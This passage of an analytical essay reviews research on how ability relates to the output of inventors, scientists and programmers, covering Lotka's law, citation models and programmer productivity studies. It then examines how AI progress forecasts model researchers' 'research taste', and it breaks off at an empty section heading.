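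Agarwal and Gaule count papers and citations, which makes their Olympiad study the best of the four on this question. But their averages include participants who left mathematics for fields such as banking and so published no mathematics papers, however talented they were. Part of the 2.6 percent increase per point could therefore arise because higher scorers were more likely to stay in the field. Measuring how much working scientists differ in output, and how much of that difference comes from ability, requires data on people who are all doing research.

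### Family background and exposure

In New York, test scores explain only part of the gap between rich and poor children in the rate of becoming inventors. Matching the groups on third-grade mathematics scores reduces the gap from 1.41 to 0.97 inventors per 1,000, or by 31 percent. Matching them on eighth-grade scores reduces it by 48 percent. Bell and colleagues suggest that poorer children start out roughly level and fall behind at school, but accept that later tests might be better at measuring ability that was there from the start.

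If schooling raises test scores, some of the apparent effect of ability in a curve based on scores at age 18 or 20 is due to good schools and educated parents. Scores at age eight reflect less of this influence but probably measure adult ability with more random error, which would make the curve look flatter than it should.

Comparing girls with boys is cleaner, because their third-grade math scores were almost the same. In the United States, 82 percent of 40-year-old inventors are men, and third-grade scores explain only 2.4 percent of the gap in invention rates between the sexes in New York. A girl with a very high score was much less likely to become an inventor than a boy with the same score. A single curve for all children therefore averages quite different curves.

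Contact with inventors is part of the missing influence. Of children whose fathers held patents, 18 in 1,000 became inventors, compared with 2 in 1,000 of other children. Inherited talent could account for that, so Bell and colleagues looked at what the children invented. They used 445 narrow classes of technology, with separate classes for modulators and oscillators, for example. Nearly one in 1,000 inventors' children patented in the same class as their father, but fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 patented in the most closely related class. Genes might make someone good at electronics, but they are unlikely to make someone better at modulators than at oscillators. The father's work, or the people he knew, must have directed some children towards a particular field.

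That evidence shows that exposure affects what people invent, but not necessarily whether they invent at all. To study whether they do, Bell and colleagues looked at children whose families moved. Among children who moved to areas with many inventors, those who arrived younger were more likely to invent. Bell and colleagues estimate that growing up in a place like Austin instead of New Orleans raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37 percent. This assumes that families who move when their children are young don't differ in other relevant ways from those who move later. If the chance of becoming an inventor rises by a factor of 2.6 per SD of mathematical ability, a 37 percent increase corresponds to about a third of an SD, or 5 IQ points.

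Family background matters in Finland too, although university is free there and incomes are much more equal. In the sample with IQ scores, men with a master's-educated parent were 2.9 percentage points more likely to become inventors than other men. Holding IQ constant reduced the gap only to 2.3 points, almost twice the average rate for Finnish men.

Parents who go to university differ from other parents in many ways, so Aghion and colleagues also estimated the effect of parents' education using the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when that parent was 19. Finland opened several new universities in those years, which made studying easier for some people and not for others. This method gave a larger estimated effect on the chance of inventing, 3 to 5 percentage points for sons and daughters together, compared with an average chance of only 0.7 percent. The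 estimate strictly applies only to families in which a parent went to university because one was nearby, and those parents may have been especially able.

The Finnish data at first show the same pattern as New York, with a larger benefit from educated parents among men in the top tenth of IQ. This extra benefit disappears in the more reliable analysis, which is based on distance to a university. That analysis therefore does not support the idea that a good background matters most for the cleverest, but such estimates are imprecise and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

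These influences distort the curve in both directions. Clever children tend to have educated, well-off parents, so part of the apparent effect of ability is really the effect of family. But many clever children never meet an inventor or consider becoming one, which lowers the average at high scores and makes the curve understate what ability could do with better opportunities. The curve for high-income children in New York is less affected by this lack of exposure, and it is the steeper of the two curves.

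The total effect of background could be large. Bell and colleagues estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and people from lower-income families invented at the same rate as white men from the top fifth of incomes. They warn that some of these potential inventors may now be doing equally valuable work. By comparison, raising everyone's ability by one SD would multiply the number of inventors by 3.7 in the model with a cut-off at 2.5.

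## Whether the skewed output of scientists reflects skewed ability

Even among people who do publish research, output is very unequal. In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka went through ten years of *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of chemistry papers, and counted the entries for every author whose surname began with A or B. He credited each paper to its senior author only. Of the 6,891 chemists, 58 percent had one paper, while the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346. Lotka also counted 1,325 physicists in a history of outstanding contributions to physics. In both groups, the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². This is Lotka's law. Since the shares must add up to 1, its full form is

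share of authors with *n* papers = 0.608 / *n*²

Under the law, 60.8 percent of authors have one paper, 15.2 percent have two and 0.6 percent have exactly ten. About 6.4 percent have ten or more.

*Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) shows that Lotka got his exponents, 1.89 for chemists and 2.02 for physicists, by fitting a straight line to a graph with logarithmic scales. This kind of fit gave the wrong exponent in Newman's test with simulated numbers. Lotka also left out of the fit the chemists with more than 30 papers, although they had written 17 percent of the papers. His law predicts their output badly. It implies that about a dozen of the 6,891 chemists should have had more papers than Abderhalden, who had the most. *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law* (Smolinsky, 2015) gets a better match to the full data for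 chemists by multiplying the power law by e^(−0.017*n*). This factor is 0.84 at ten papers and 0.18 at 100, so it mainly reduces the predicted number of chemists with very many papers.

The exponent varies a lot in modern data. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) covers 23,460 authors of papers on AI and finds a best-fitting exponent of 2.84, which implies that 81 percent of authors have one paper and only 0.1 percent have ten. *Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity* (2021) reports an exponent of 1.97 for research on brain concussion, very close to Lotka's. But 70 percent of the 23,767 authors had one paper, ten percentage points more than the fitted curve implies. *Power Law Distributions of Patents as Indicators of Innovation* (2012) finds exponents from 1.66 in Japan to 2.37 in Poland. Under a pure power law, Japan would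 have 46 applicants with one patent for every applicant with ten, and Poland would have 234. Many patent applicants are companies, so these figures are weak evidence about individual inventors.

### Skewed counts from equally able scientists

Scientists who were all equally able could still produce something very like Lotka's law. Suppose each starts with one paper and doubles their total every five years, and half of those still working leave science in every five-year period. Half of them will then reach two papers, a quarter will reach four and an eighth will reach eight. In general, a share 1/*n* will reach *n* papers, so the share who stop at exactly *n* is

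1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1) = 1 / [*n*(*n* + 1)]

which is close to an inverse square when *n* is large. Half of the scientists have one paper and 0.9 percent have ten, though they differ only in how long they stayed. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) derives Lotka's law in much this way, from output that grows exponentially over careers of random length. Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, also obtained an inverse square law, as a limiting case of a process in which each success makes the next more likely.

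Real output grows more slowly than that, but career length still matters a great deal. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. Among those who never wrote a highly cited paper, the total number of papers grew on average as the 1.55th power of time, so a career twice as long produced about three times as many papers. Among those with the most highly cited papers, a career twice as long produced about four times as many.

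Team size can have an even larger effect. If ten students in a laboratory each write one paper a year and their supervisor is listed as an author on all of them, the supervisor's count grows ten times as fast as a student's. Lotka noticed that crediting only the senior author gave Abderhalden papers that were not the work of one person. Early success also helps to bring in funds, and a well-funded laboratory can employ more students.

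Luck can also make output look very skewed. Suppose every researcher in a field publishes an average of half a paper per decade in its leading journals. About 61 percent will have none in a given decade, so a count of authors will miss them. Of the rest, 77 percent will have one paper, 19 percent two and 3 percent three, but fewer than one in a billion will have ten. Luck can therefore explain why most authors have only one paper. For some to have dozens, researchers must differ in some lasting way, or their successes must build on each other.

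Ability could be part of any of these explanations except luck. More able scientists may stay in research longer, win more grants and attract more students. If so, part of the effect of career length or team size is an indirect effect of ability. The counts alone can't show how large that part is.

### Heavy tails and the choice of measure

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) challenged the common assumption among psychologists that individual performance follows a bell curve. They collected 198 samples with 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Most were researchers who had published in one of the five leading journals in their field between 2000 and mid-2009. O'Boyle and Aguinis compared how well a bell curve and a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, fitted each sample. The Pareto distribution fitted better in all 54 research fields. In agriculture,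 for example, 460 of 25,006 authors had ten or more papers, whereas a bell curve would predict about 35.

But Lotka's law would predict about 1,600, so it is wrong too. The bell curve was also a very weak alternative to test against. With agriculture's average of 1.9 papers and SD of 2.5, it would give 23 percent of authors fewer than zero papers. O'Boyle and Aguinis showed that the Pareto distribution fitted much better than the bell curve, but a lognormal distribution or a power law with a cutoff might have fitted better still.

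Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the way researchers measure performance often creates the heavy tail. They argued that a suitable measure must reflect behaviour, combine many behaviours, include the full range of workers and performance, cover a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and not be distorted by workers' motives. When they used measures closer to this standard, a bell curve fitted better.

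Selection can make research skill skewed among published scientists even if it follows a bell curve in the population. Suppose only people more than two standard deviations above average in skill ever publish in a leading journal. Most of them would be just above that cutoff, and a few would be far above it.

| Skill, in SDs above average | Share of published authors |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 73% |
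| 2.5 to 3.0 | 21% |
| 3.0 to 3.5 | 5% |
| Above 3.5 | 1% |

A graph of these shares slopes steeply down to the right, much like a graph of papers per author, because it shows only one end of a bell curve. But this kind of selection doesn't explain the longest tails, because the shares in the table fall by a larger factor at each step, while in a power law the factor shrinks.

The two sides also mean different things by performance. Beck, Beatty and Sackett mean what workers do, while O'Boyle and Aguinis often count the results. Researchers' effort and care might follow a bell curve even if their publication counts don't. Chambers (2016), in *Evaluating Indicators of Job Performance*, found that managers' ratings fitted a bell curve while objective measures were skewed, as we would expect if raters compress large differences. The skewed counts are the relevant measure for a question about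 output, provided they compare people with similar jobs and career lengths.

### Separating luck from lasting differences

Citations are a better test of luck, because a scientist who was merely lucky with one paper should not do unusually well with all the others. Sinatra and colleagues recorded how many citations each paper received in its first ten years and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. For example, the physicist Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and the chemist John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale forced him to retire.

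They then compared two models. In the first, every paper by every scientist draws its citations from the same distribution, so scientists differ only in how many papers they write. This fitted poorly, because scientists with an exceptionally successful paper tended to have well-cited papers in general. The second model fitted much better:

citations to a paper = *Q* × *p*

Here *Q* is constant throughout a scientist's career, and *p* is luck, which changes with every paper but has the same distribution for everyone. All the quantities in the next table have lognormal distributions in the model. The last two columns are relative to the median.

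| | Variance of the logarithm | One SD above the median | Top 0.1 percent begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck with one paper (*p*) | 0.93 | 2.6 times | 20 times |
| Lasting factor (*Q*) | 0.21 | 1.6 times | 4.1 times |
| Number of papers | 0.33 | 1.8 times | 5.9 times |

For a single paper, luck matters far more than *Q*, which accounts for only 18 percent of the variance in the logarithm of citations. Good and bad luck tend to average out over a career, and with 28 papers, the median in this group, luck contributes only about 7 percent of the variance in the logarithm of total citations. Daniel and Todd conclude that total citations differ mainly because of *Q*, but productivity is probably the larger influence, because total citations also rise in proportion to the number of papers, which varies more than *Q*.

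Scientists with a higher *Q* also write more papers. Sinatra and colleagues call the association slight, but their figures imply a correlation of 0.34. If some ability raises citations per paper and the number of papers by 50 percent each, it raises total citations by 125 percent. Multiplying the two factors would make total citations rise convexly with ability even if each factor rose linearly, which is a small version of Shockley's argument about multiplied skills.

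*Q* does seem to describe something lasting. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately from the first and second halves of each scientist's papers, and for 95 percent of scientists the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. Ranking scientists by *Q* also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, and much better than by number of papers. Forecasts of individual careers were less successful. Sinatra and colleagues used each scientist's first 20 papers to predict the later h-index, the largest number *h* for which a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The true value was within two SDs of the prediction for 71 percent of scientists, compared with the roughly 95 percent expected if the model's uncertainty estimates had been correct.

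Later studies support parts of the model and conflict with others. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) found that the biggest success comes at a random point in other creative careers too. People famous for a single song or film usually had a low *Q*, so under the model their success was due to luck. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu and colleagues, 2017) found that many people have a period in which all their work does unusually well. A scientist's best and second-best papers therefore tend to come close together, which would not happen if *Q* never changed.

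Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, questions whether *Q* measures talent at all. Earlier work used identical misprints in different reference lists to estimate that scientists copy about 80 percent of their citations from other papers. Simkin simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. They copied most of their citations from earlier ones, and were more likely to copy a citation if the cited scientist already had many. In over half the simulations, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If citations were completely random, the chance of that would be 0.2 percent.

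Simkin also found an error in how Sinatra and colleagues calculated one prediction of the model without *Q*. Correcting it brought the two models' predictions much closer together, although the model with *Q* still fitted better.

Reputation could therefore produce lasting differences in citations without any difference in talent. But the scientists in Simkin's model publish all their papers at once, whereas in a real career a growing reputation should help later papers more than early ones. Sinatra and colleagues found no such trend after allowing for the number of papers. Simkin accepts that citations are not completely random. Winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are about 29 times as likely as other mathematicians to be among the 100,000 most cited scientists. But only six of the 22 winners are on that list, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem,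 is not.

*Q* is not an ability score. Sinatra and colleagues don't know why some scientists have a higher *Q*, and suggest that education, institutions and the size of the research community might all contribute. Of the nearly 237,000 authors in their data, they also studied only those who had stayed in physics for 20 years.

### Past results and predictions

Daniel and Todd distinguish "ex-post" performance, which we measure after people have done the work, from "ex-ante" performance, which we could have predicted beforehand. Only ex-ante performance is relevant to a curve of average output against ability.

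Output can be very skewed even when the predictions are not, as in the earlier example of intelligence plus luck. The same can happen if output equals intelligence times luck. For example, the luck factor could be unrelated to intelligence and equal 0.5 for nine people in ten and 5.5 for the tenth, so that it averages 1.

| Intelligence | Output with ordinary luck | Output with great luck | Average output |
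|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 550 | 100 |
| 115 | 57.5 | 632.5 | 115 |
| 130 | 65 | 715 | 130 |

The lucky tenth produce 55 percent of all output, and the highest producers of all are both lucky and intelligent. But average output rises in a straight line with intelligence. The same holds for any distribution of luck with a finite average, because

average output at a given intelligence = intelligence × average luck

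Daniel and Todd think predictions for complex work are often heavy-tailed, though they say they base this more on general impressions than on the studies they reviewed. Their best evidence comes from science, where past citations predict future ones. But a record of past papers reflects everything that stays the same about a scientist, including persistence, field, employer and reputation, whereas a test score reflects only part of that. Even the predictable part of scientists' results is less skewed than the results themselves. If we knew every physicist's *Q* exactly, the top 1 percent would account for 3.1 percent of expected citations per paper, whereas the most cited 1 percent actually receive 7 percent of total citations.

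### Three SDs of ability and a thirtyfold gap in output

A correlation between ability and output is enough to estimate how much of the skew ability explains. Suppose the logarithm of output follows a bell curve with an SD of *s*, and its correlation with ability is *r*. If the relationship is log-linear, then

factor by which one SD of ability multiplies output = e^(*rs*)

With *s* = 1.1 and *r* = 0.3, each SD of ability multiplies output by e^0.33, or about 1.4, so three SDs multiply it by about 2.7. But the top 0.1 percent of people by output start 3.09 SDs above the median in log output, so they each produce at least e^(1.1 × 3.09), or about 30, times as much as the median person.

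People who produce 30 times the median would average only 0.93 SD above the mean in ability. That much ability multiplies output by 1.36, and the remaining factor of 22 comes from everything else. The curve is still convex, but much less steep than the distribution of output might suggest. At one, two and three SDs above the mean, output is 1.39, 1.93 and 2.69 times that of a person of average ability, so the successive gains are 0.39, 0.54 and 0.76.

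A gap of 30 times is realistic for some measures of scientific output and too large for others. In Daniel and Todd's figures, the top 0.1 percent begin at 5.9 times the median for papers by long-career physicists, 14 times for those physicists' citations, and 36 times for papers in *Nature* with credit divided among co-authors. The next table shows how much three SDs of ability would multiply output under different assumptions.

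| Output | SD of log output | Top 0.1 percent begins at | Three SDs of ability if *r* = 0.1 | If *r* = 0.3 | If *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers by long-career physicists | 0.57 | 5.9 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Citations to the same physicists | 0.85 | 14 times | 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 3.6 times |
| The example above | 1.1 | 30 times | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 5.2 times |

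It is unclear which correlation between ability and output applies to scientists. Estimates in earlier sections range from 0.16 for creative achievement to 0.51 for job performance. Many studies also use raw counts of output instead of logarithms, which makes the correlation look weaker because a few very large values dominate. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 with the logarithm of output would be only about 0.22 with output itself.

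### Scientists' narrow range of scores

Correlations among scientists also look weaker because universities, like firms that hire by test score, have already selected them partly for ability. The usual correction for this is

corrected *r* = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

where *u* is the SD of scores in the whole population divided by the SD among scientists. Suppose the correlation among scientists is 0.2, and their IQs have an SD of nine points instead of 15. The corrected correlation is 0.32.

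If the logarithm of scientists' output has an SD of 1.1, nine more IQ points, or one SD among scientists, multiply output by 1.25. Fifteen points, or one SD in the general population, multiply it by 1.44, and three population SDs multiply it by 3.0. Someone who mistook the SD of scientists' IQs for the usual 15 points would put that last figure at only 1.9. If the SD of scientists' IQs were only six points, it would be 5.2 instead of 3.0. Restriction of range can therefore hide much of the effect of ability, but in these examples even the corrected effect is far smaller than the thirtyfold gap in output.

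The correction assumes that the relationship between ability and log output has the same slope within the range of scientists' scores as outside it, so it can't help decide whether that is true, which is part of what the three views dispute. It also corrects only for selection on test scores. If people with lower scores become scientists because they are unusually persistent or creative, those strengths will partly hide the effect of ability among scientists, and the correction won't fully recover it.

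Direct measurements of ability and output among working researchers are scarce. In Daniel and Todd's review, the only estimate of the slope between them comes from Agarwal and Gaule's study of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Among contestants who went on to earn a doctorate in mathematics, each extra point was associated with about 4 percent more citations, which compounds to 48 percent over ten points. Daniel and Todd report that this result was almost as strong as the one for all contestants, which suggests that the relationship does not arise only because higher scorers were more likely to stay in mathematics. If the scores of those with doctorates had an SD of ten points and the logarithm of their citations had an SD of 1.1, the correlation would be about 0.36.

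That is close to the 0.3 in the example, but an SD among olympiad contestants is much smaller than an SD in the population. If the contestants were the top one in 10,000 people by mathematical ability, their SD would be only about 0.23 of the population's, and one population SD would multiply citations by more than five. Such a steep curve is possible in mathematics, since an average person probably couldn't write a research paper. But contestants also differ in how much they have trained, and small countries choose their teams from far fewer students than large ones do. The spread of ability among contestants could therefore be much wider, and the curve much flatter.

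## How much programmers differ, and whether ability explains it

Differences in output are easier to measure among programmers, who can all attempt the same task, than among scientists, whose paper counts reflect work on different problems they chose themselves. McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, calls a tenfold difference in productivity between equally experienced programmers one of the most replicated results in software engineering. The claim dates from the 1960s, when the figure was even larger.

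### The original 28-to-1 ratio

The figure comes from a 1968 paper by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*. Its main purpose was to test whether programmers find errors faster when they work directly at a terminal (online) than when they hand in each run and wait two hours for the result (offline). Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the way through a maze. They debugged one program online and the other offline.

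Programmers generally debugged faster online, but Sackman and colleagues thought the differences between individuals were perhaps the more important practical finding. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28.

Prechelt (1999) points out in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* that this ratio compares people across the online and offline groups. That is unfair to the offline programmers because their recorded hours included waiting time. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14. Three of the twelve also wrote in assembly language, which spells out individual machine instructions, instead of the recommended higher-level language, and two of those three were the slowest of all. Without them, the largest ratio falls to 9.5. Prechelt doubts that most programmers would call writing in assembly the same task, though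 choosing a language that is slower to write in could count as a lack of skill.

In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen re-analysed the data by adding up each person's coding and debugging time, leaving out the assembly programmers, and comparing only people who worked under the same conditions. In the resulting groups of four or five, the slowest person took, on average, about four times as long as the fastest.

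### Why best-to-worst ratios grow with the group

A larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally fast and someone exceptionally slow, so the ratio of best to worst grows with group size even if programmers in general are no more varied. The next table shows the average ratios when productivity is lognormal with an SD of 55 percent of the mean, the average Jørgensen found across 21 programming tasks. He gives the ratios of 4 and 9, and the rest follow from the same distribution.

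| Programmers in the group | Best to worst | Best to median | 90th percentile to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 14 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 494 | 24 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

The best of 40 programmers is therefore about ten times as productive as the worst, but far less than ten times as productive as the typical one.

Comparing the best programmer with the median is usually more useful than comparing the best with the worst, because a company that fails to hire the best candidate will probably hire an ordinary one. The worst time also has no upper limit, since a person can struggle with a program for weeks or never finish it. But even the ratio of best to median grows slowly with group size, so a fixed percentile is safer for comparing studies of different sizes.

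### Typical differences

Prechelt collected working times from 61 tasks and 614 people, and compared only people who did the same task under roughly the same conditions. He split each group into a slower and a faster half and divided the slower half's median time by the faster half's. The ratio was usually below two, though it was often higher when people wrote a program from scratch. The slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter, and rarely more than four times as long.

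Most of these people were computer science students, who may differ less than programmers in industry, some of whom have no formal training. However, Prechelt also cites a study of 166 professionals from 35 organisations, in which the ratio between the halves was 1.9. A bigger problem is that many of the experiments let people hand in imperfect work, so some of the fast programmers may have been careless.

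Differences look much larger in one company's records, which Jørgensen cites. Almost 200 programmers worked on the same application over 12 years. The most productive quarter of them completed 77 percent of the tasks, and one person completed 8.3 percent, about 16 times an equal share. But not everyone worked on the application full time, so these figures partly reflect hours worked.

### Differences within one person

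A programmer who is slow on one task may be fast on the next. Nichols measured how often this happens in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), using data from courses that the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University taught between 2000 and 2006. He chose the 494 students, mostly professionals, who had completed the same ten exercises in C.

On a single exercise, the slowest student took up to 55 times as long as the fastest. Over all ten exercises, the largest ratio was 17, and half of the students were within a factor of two of each other. A student's best and worst ranks on the exercises were 249 places apart on average, and 482 of the 494 students finished at least one exercise in less than the average time. Nichols concludes that about half of the variation in working time was variation within individual students, and advises managers not to rank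 programmers by productivity because the measurements are mostly noise.

Jørgensen analysed the same data using the logarithm of productivity and attributed 63 percent of the variance to lasting differences between people and 37 percent to variation within each person. He found almost the same split among 20 Norwegian professionals.

Nichols's advice is sound for rankings based on one or two tasks, but good and bad days largely cancel out over ten tasks. On Jørgensen's figures, lasting differences between students would account for about 94 percent of the variance in their averages over the course. These differences are also fairly large. A programmer whose lasting productivity is one SD above the median would be 1.6 times as productive as the median programmer, and the top 1 percent would begin at about three times the median. The SD of lasting productivity is about 50 percent of the mean,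 close to the 48 percent that Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch found in complex jobs generally.

Early success probably doesn't explain these differences, as it might for scientists' publications. Jørgensen found that programmers with more experience were slightly less productive, if anything, and that the gaps between programmers did not steadily widen with experience. He thinks it more likely that factors such as skill and motivation multiply each other's effects. This would produce a lognormal distribution, which fit ten of his 21 tasks best, but a power law with a cutoff fit another ten best.

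### Hours saved and tasks completed

Sackman and colleagues advised employers to identify poor programmers, because the slowest people were much further from the average than the fastest. Jørgensen advises companies hiring permanent staff to look for the very best, because the most productive people are further from the average than the least productive. Both are right, because Sackman and colleagues measured hours per task, while Jørgensen measures tasks per hour.

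Measuring hours per task rather than tasks per week also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose three programmers, each one SD above the last in ability, need nine, six and four hours for a task. The first step in ability saves three hours and the second saves two, so returns diminish. In a 36-hour week, the same three people complete four, six and nine tasks, so the first step adds two tasks and the second adds three. A customer with one fixed job therefore gains less from the second step than from the first, while a company hiring someone for a year gains more.

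### Whether ability tests predict programming performance

None of the figures so far include ability scores. Sackman and colleagues did give their programmers a written test, but it measured knowledge of programming rather than reasoning. In a second experiment, with nine trainees, test scores were related to course grades but not consistently to performance in the experiment. The test didn't predict the experienced programmers' performance either. Sackman and colleagues suggested that a general programming skill matters most at the start of a career and later gives way to more specialised skills.

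Duvall (1981), in *Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test*, found that aptitude test scores did not significantly predict supervisors' ratings of 32 programmers at a tax-processing company.

These results are weak evidence that ability doesn't matter. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 32 people would produce a significant result only about 39 percent of the time, and a study of 12 people about 15 percent. Duvall's study also used supervisors' ratings, which can miss much of what able workers do.

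Bergersen and Gustafsson (2011), in *Programming Skill, Knowledge and Working Memory Among Professional Software Developers*, studied working memory, the capacity to hold and use information in the mind, which is closely related to reasoning ability. According to *What makes a great programmer?* (2011), a summary of the study, a good working memory helps programmers mainly because it helps them learn their trade. The effect is therefore indirect, and comparing only programmers with equal knowledge would hide most of it. The study also found an association between working memory and years of experience, and Bergersen and Gustafsson suspect that people with poor working memory are more likely to leave the profession. If so, the programmers who remain have a narrower range of scores, which will make correlations among them too low, as it does among scientists.

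If ability scores had a correlation of 0.3 with lasting productivity, each standard deviation of ability would raise productivity by about 15 percent, much as in other complex jobs. At this slow a rise, a straight line and a log-linear curve are too similar to distinguish in small studies like these.

### Tasks that few programmers can finish

Working times also leave out people who fail. Jørgensen includes a study in which 100 professional developers attempted five short tasks. On the easiest, 96 produced an acceptable solution, and among them, those at the 90th percentile of productivity were 2.7 times as productive as those at the 10th. On the hardest, only 15 succeeded, and the ratio was 1.3. The gap looks smaller on the hardest task because the ratio excludes the 85 who failed.

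Counting failures could show a curve that does not appear in working times. The next table applies the cut-off model used earlier for inventors to these two tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 between ability and performance.

| Ability, compared with the other developers | Chance of solving the easiest task | Chance of solving the hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 96.7% | 14% |
| +1 SD | 98.4% | 22% |
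| +2 SD | 99.3% | 32% |

Each step in ability adds less than the one before on the easiest task and more on the hardest. The same programmers could therefore give a concave or a convex curve, depending on how hard the work is. Prechelt found no sign that people differ more on longer tasks, but a longer task isn't necessarily a harder one. Some of the 85 might have succeeded with more time or help from a colleague.

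### AI coding tools

The programmers timed in these studies worked without today's AI coding tools, which could narrow or widen the gaps between programmers. Suppose one programmer takes four hours to do a task and another takes eight. If a tool halves both times, the first is still twice as fast, but the difference in their output over a 40-hour week grows from five tasks to ten.

A tool that writes the code but leaves people to check it could raise or lower the ratio of a slow programmer's time to a fast one's. If both spend three hours checking and differ only in how fast they write, the tool makes them equal. If the fast one spends three hours writing and one checking, while the slow one spends five writing and three checking, the ratio rises from two to three. So the average time a tool saves doesn't show how it changes the ratio. A trial would have to measure programmers' speed without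 the tool first, then report separately how much it helps slow and fast programmers.

### What a test of convexity would need

A direct test would measure ability with enough hard questions to separate people near the top. Researchers would need to include people who later give up programming, because a sample of professionals covers too narrow a range of ability. They would also need to give everyone the same programming language and access to the same AI tools.

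Each programmer should do about ten tasks, so that good and bad days average out, and some tasks should be hard enough that most people fail. Researchers should check the quality of every solution and count failures as zero output. They should also decide in advance whether to measure hours per task, tasks per hour or the value of the software, since that choice can reverse the result.

If ability had a correlation of 0.3 with average productivity over ten tasks, researchers would need roughly 9,000 programmers for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a log-linear curve from a straight line. With a correlation of 0.5, they would need about 1,000. The courses that Nichols drew on had 3,800 students, so a large training provider could collect useful data by adding an ability test at enrolment.

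## How forecasts of AI progress use differences between human researchers

Nobody has run a test on that scale for programmers or AI researchers, so forecasters estimating how much faster AI research would go with better researchers have had to rely on surveys, small studies and their own judgement.

Some forecasts don't estimate how much more better researchers contribute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats research taste and software engineering as a single skill. METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses the model to predict when AI will automate AI research, but not how quickly AI will improve after that. METR notes that progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. Two other forecasts do estimate how much more better researchers contribute.

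### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Model, the pace of software progress depends on

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how fast a company can code and run experiments with its staff and computing power, and taste is the value it gets from each experiment. A company that doubles its taste therefore doubles its research effort without running more experiments.

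The median researcher has a taste of 1. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, estimated in December 2025 that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, has a taste of 3.7. In the model, taste is lognormally distributed, so each additional SD multiplies it by about 1.53. The last column of the table shows the values if taste instead rose in a straight line to the same level for the best human.

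| Researcher | SDs above the median | Taste in the model | Taste on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median human | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best human in 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| AI with twice the best human's lead | 6.2 | 14 | 6.4 |
| AI with three times the best human's lead | 9.3 | 51 | 9.1 |

The last row is the model's superintelligent AI researcher milestone, which AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* had already defined in nearly the same way. The two curves' values for this system differ more than fivefold. The exponential is a good approximation around the human range, but the model also caps taste, so 51 is higher than the value the model simulates.

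A survey of 12 people gives the developers some evidence for the exponential shape. They compared how much taste rises per SD between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with how much it rises per SD between the median and the top. If every SD multiplies taste by the same factor, the ratio of the two rates is 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the top researcher is the best of 100.

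The developers put little weight on this survey. A straight line from 1 to 3.7 would give a factor per SD of 1.36 over the upper part of the range and 1.53 over the whole range, a ratio of 0.89 (or 0.73 if logarithms are compared). The survey collected the opinions of only twelve people, which is weak evidence for choosing between 0.89 and 0.95.

A more basic problem is that the model's SDs are SDs of taste itself, not of test scores. A researcher at +2 SD has better taste than 98 percent of colleagues. The exponential curve therefore only restates the assumption that taste is lognormally distributed among researchers. It doesn't show how taste rises with a separate measure of ability.

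To place AI systems on the curve, the model also assumes that each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) moves a system up by the same fraction of an SD. On Lifland's December estimates, taste doubles whenever effective compute rises about 16-fold. Taste is therefore convex in SDs but concave in effective compute. If a system starts with a taste of 1, the first 16-fold increase adds 1 and the second adds 2, but the second takes 16 times as much extra compute.

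The model may also understate how much the best researchers contribute. It averages taste across all the researchers in a company, so one researcher in a thousand with a taste of 3.7 supplies only about 0.3 percent of the total. In a real company, that person might choose the research direction for hundreds of others. The developers intended to replace the average but ran out of time.

Research taste may depend more on experience than on general ability. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and this knowledge goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, even a very able AI system would have to keep running experiments to keep its taste current, and would be limited by how many it could run.

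### Converting better researchers into more researchers

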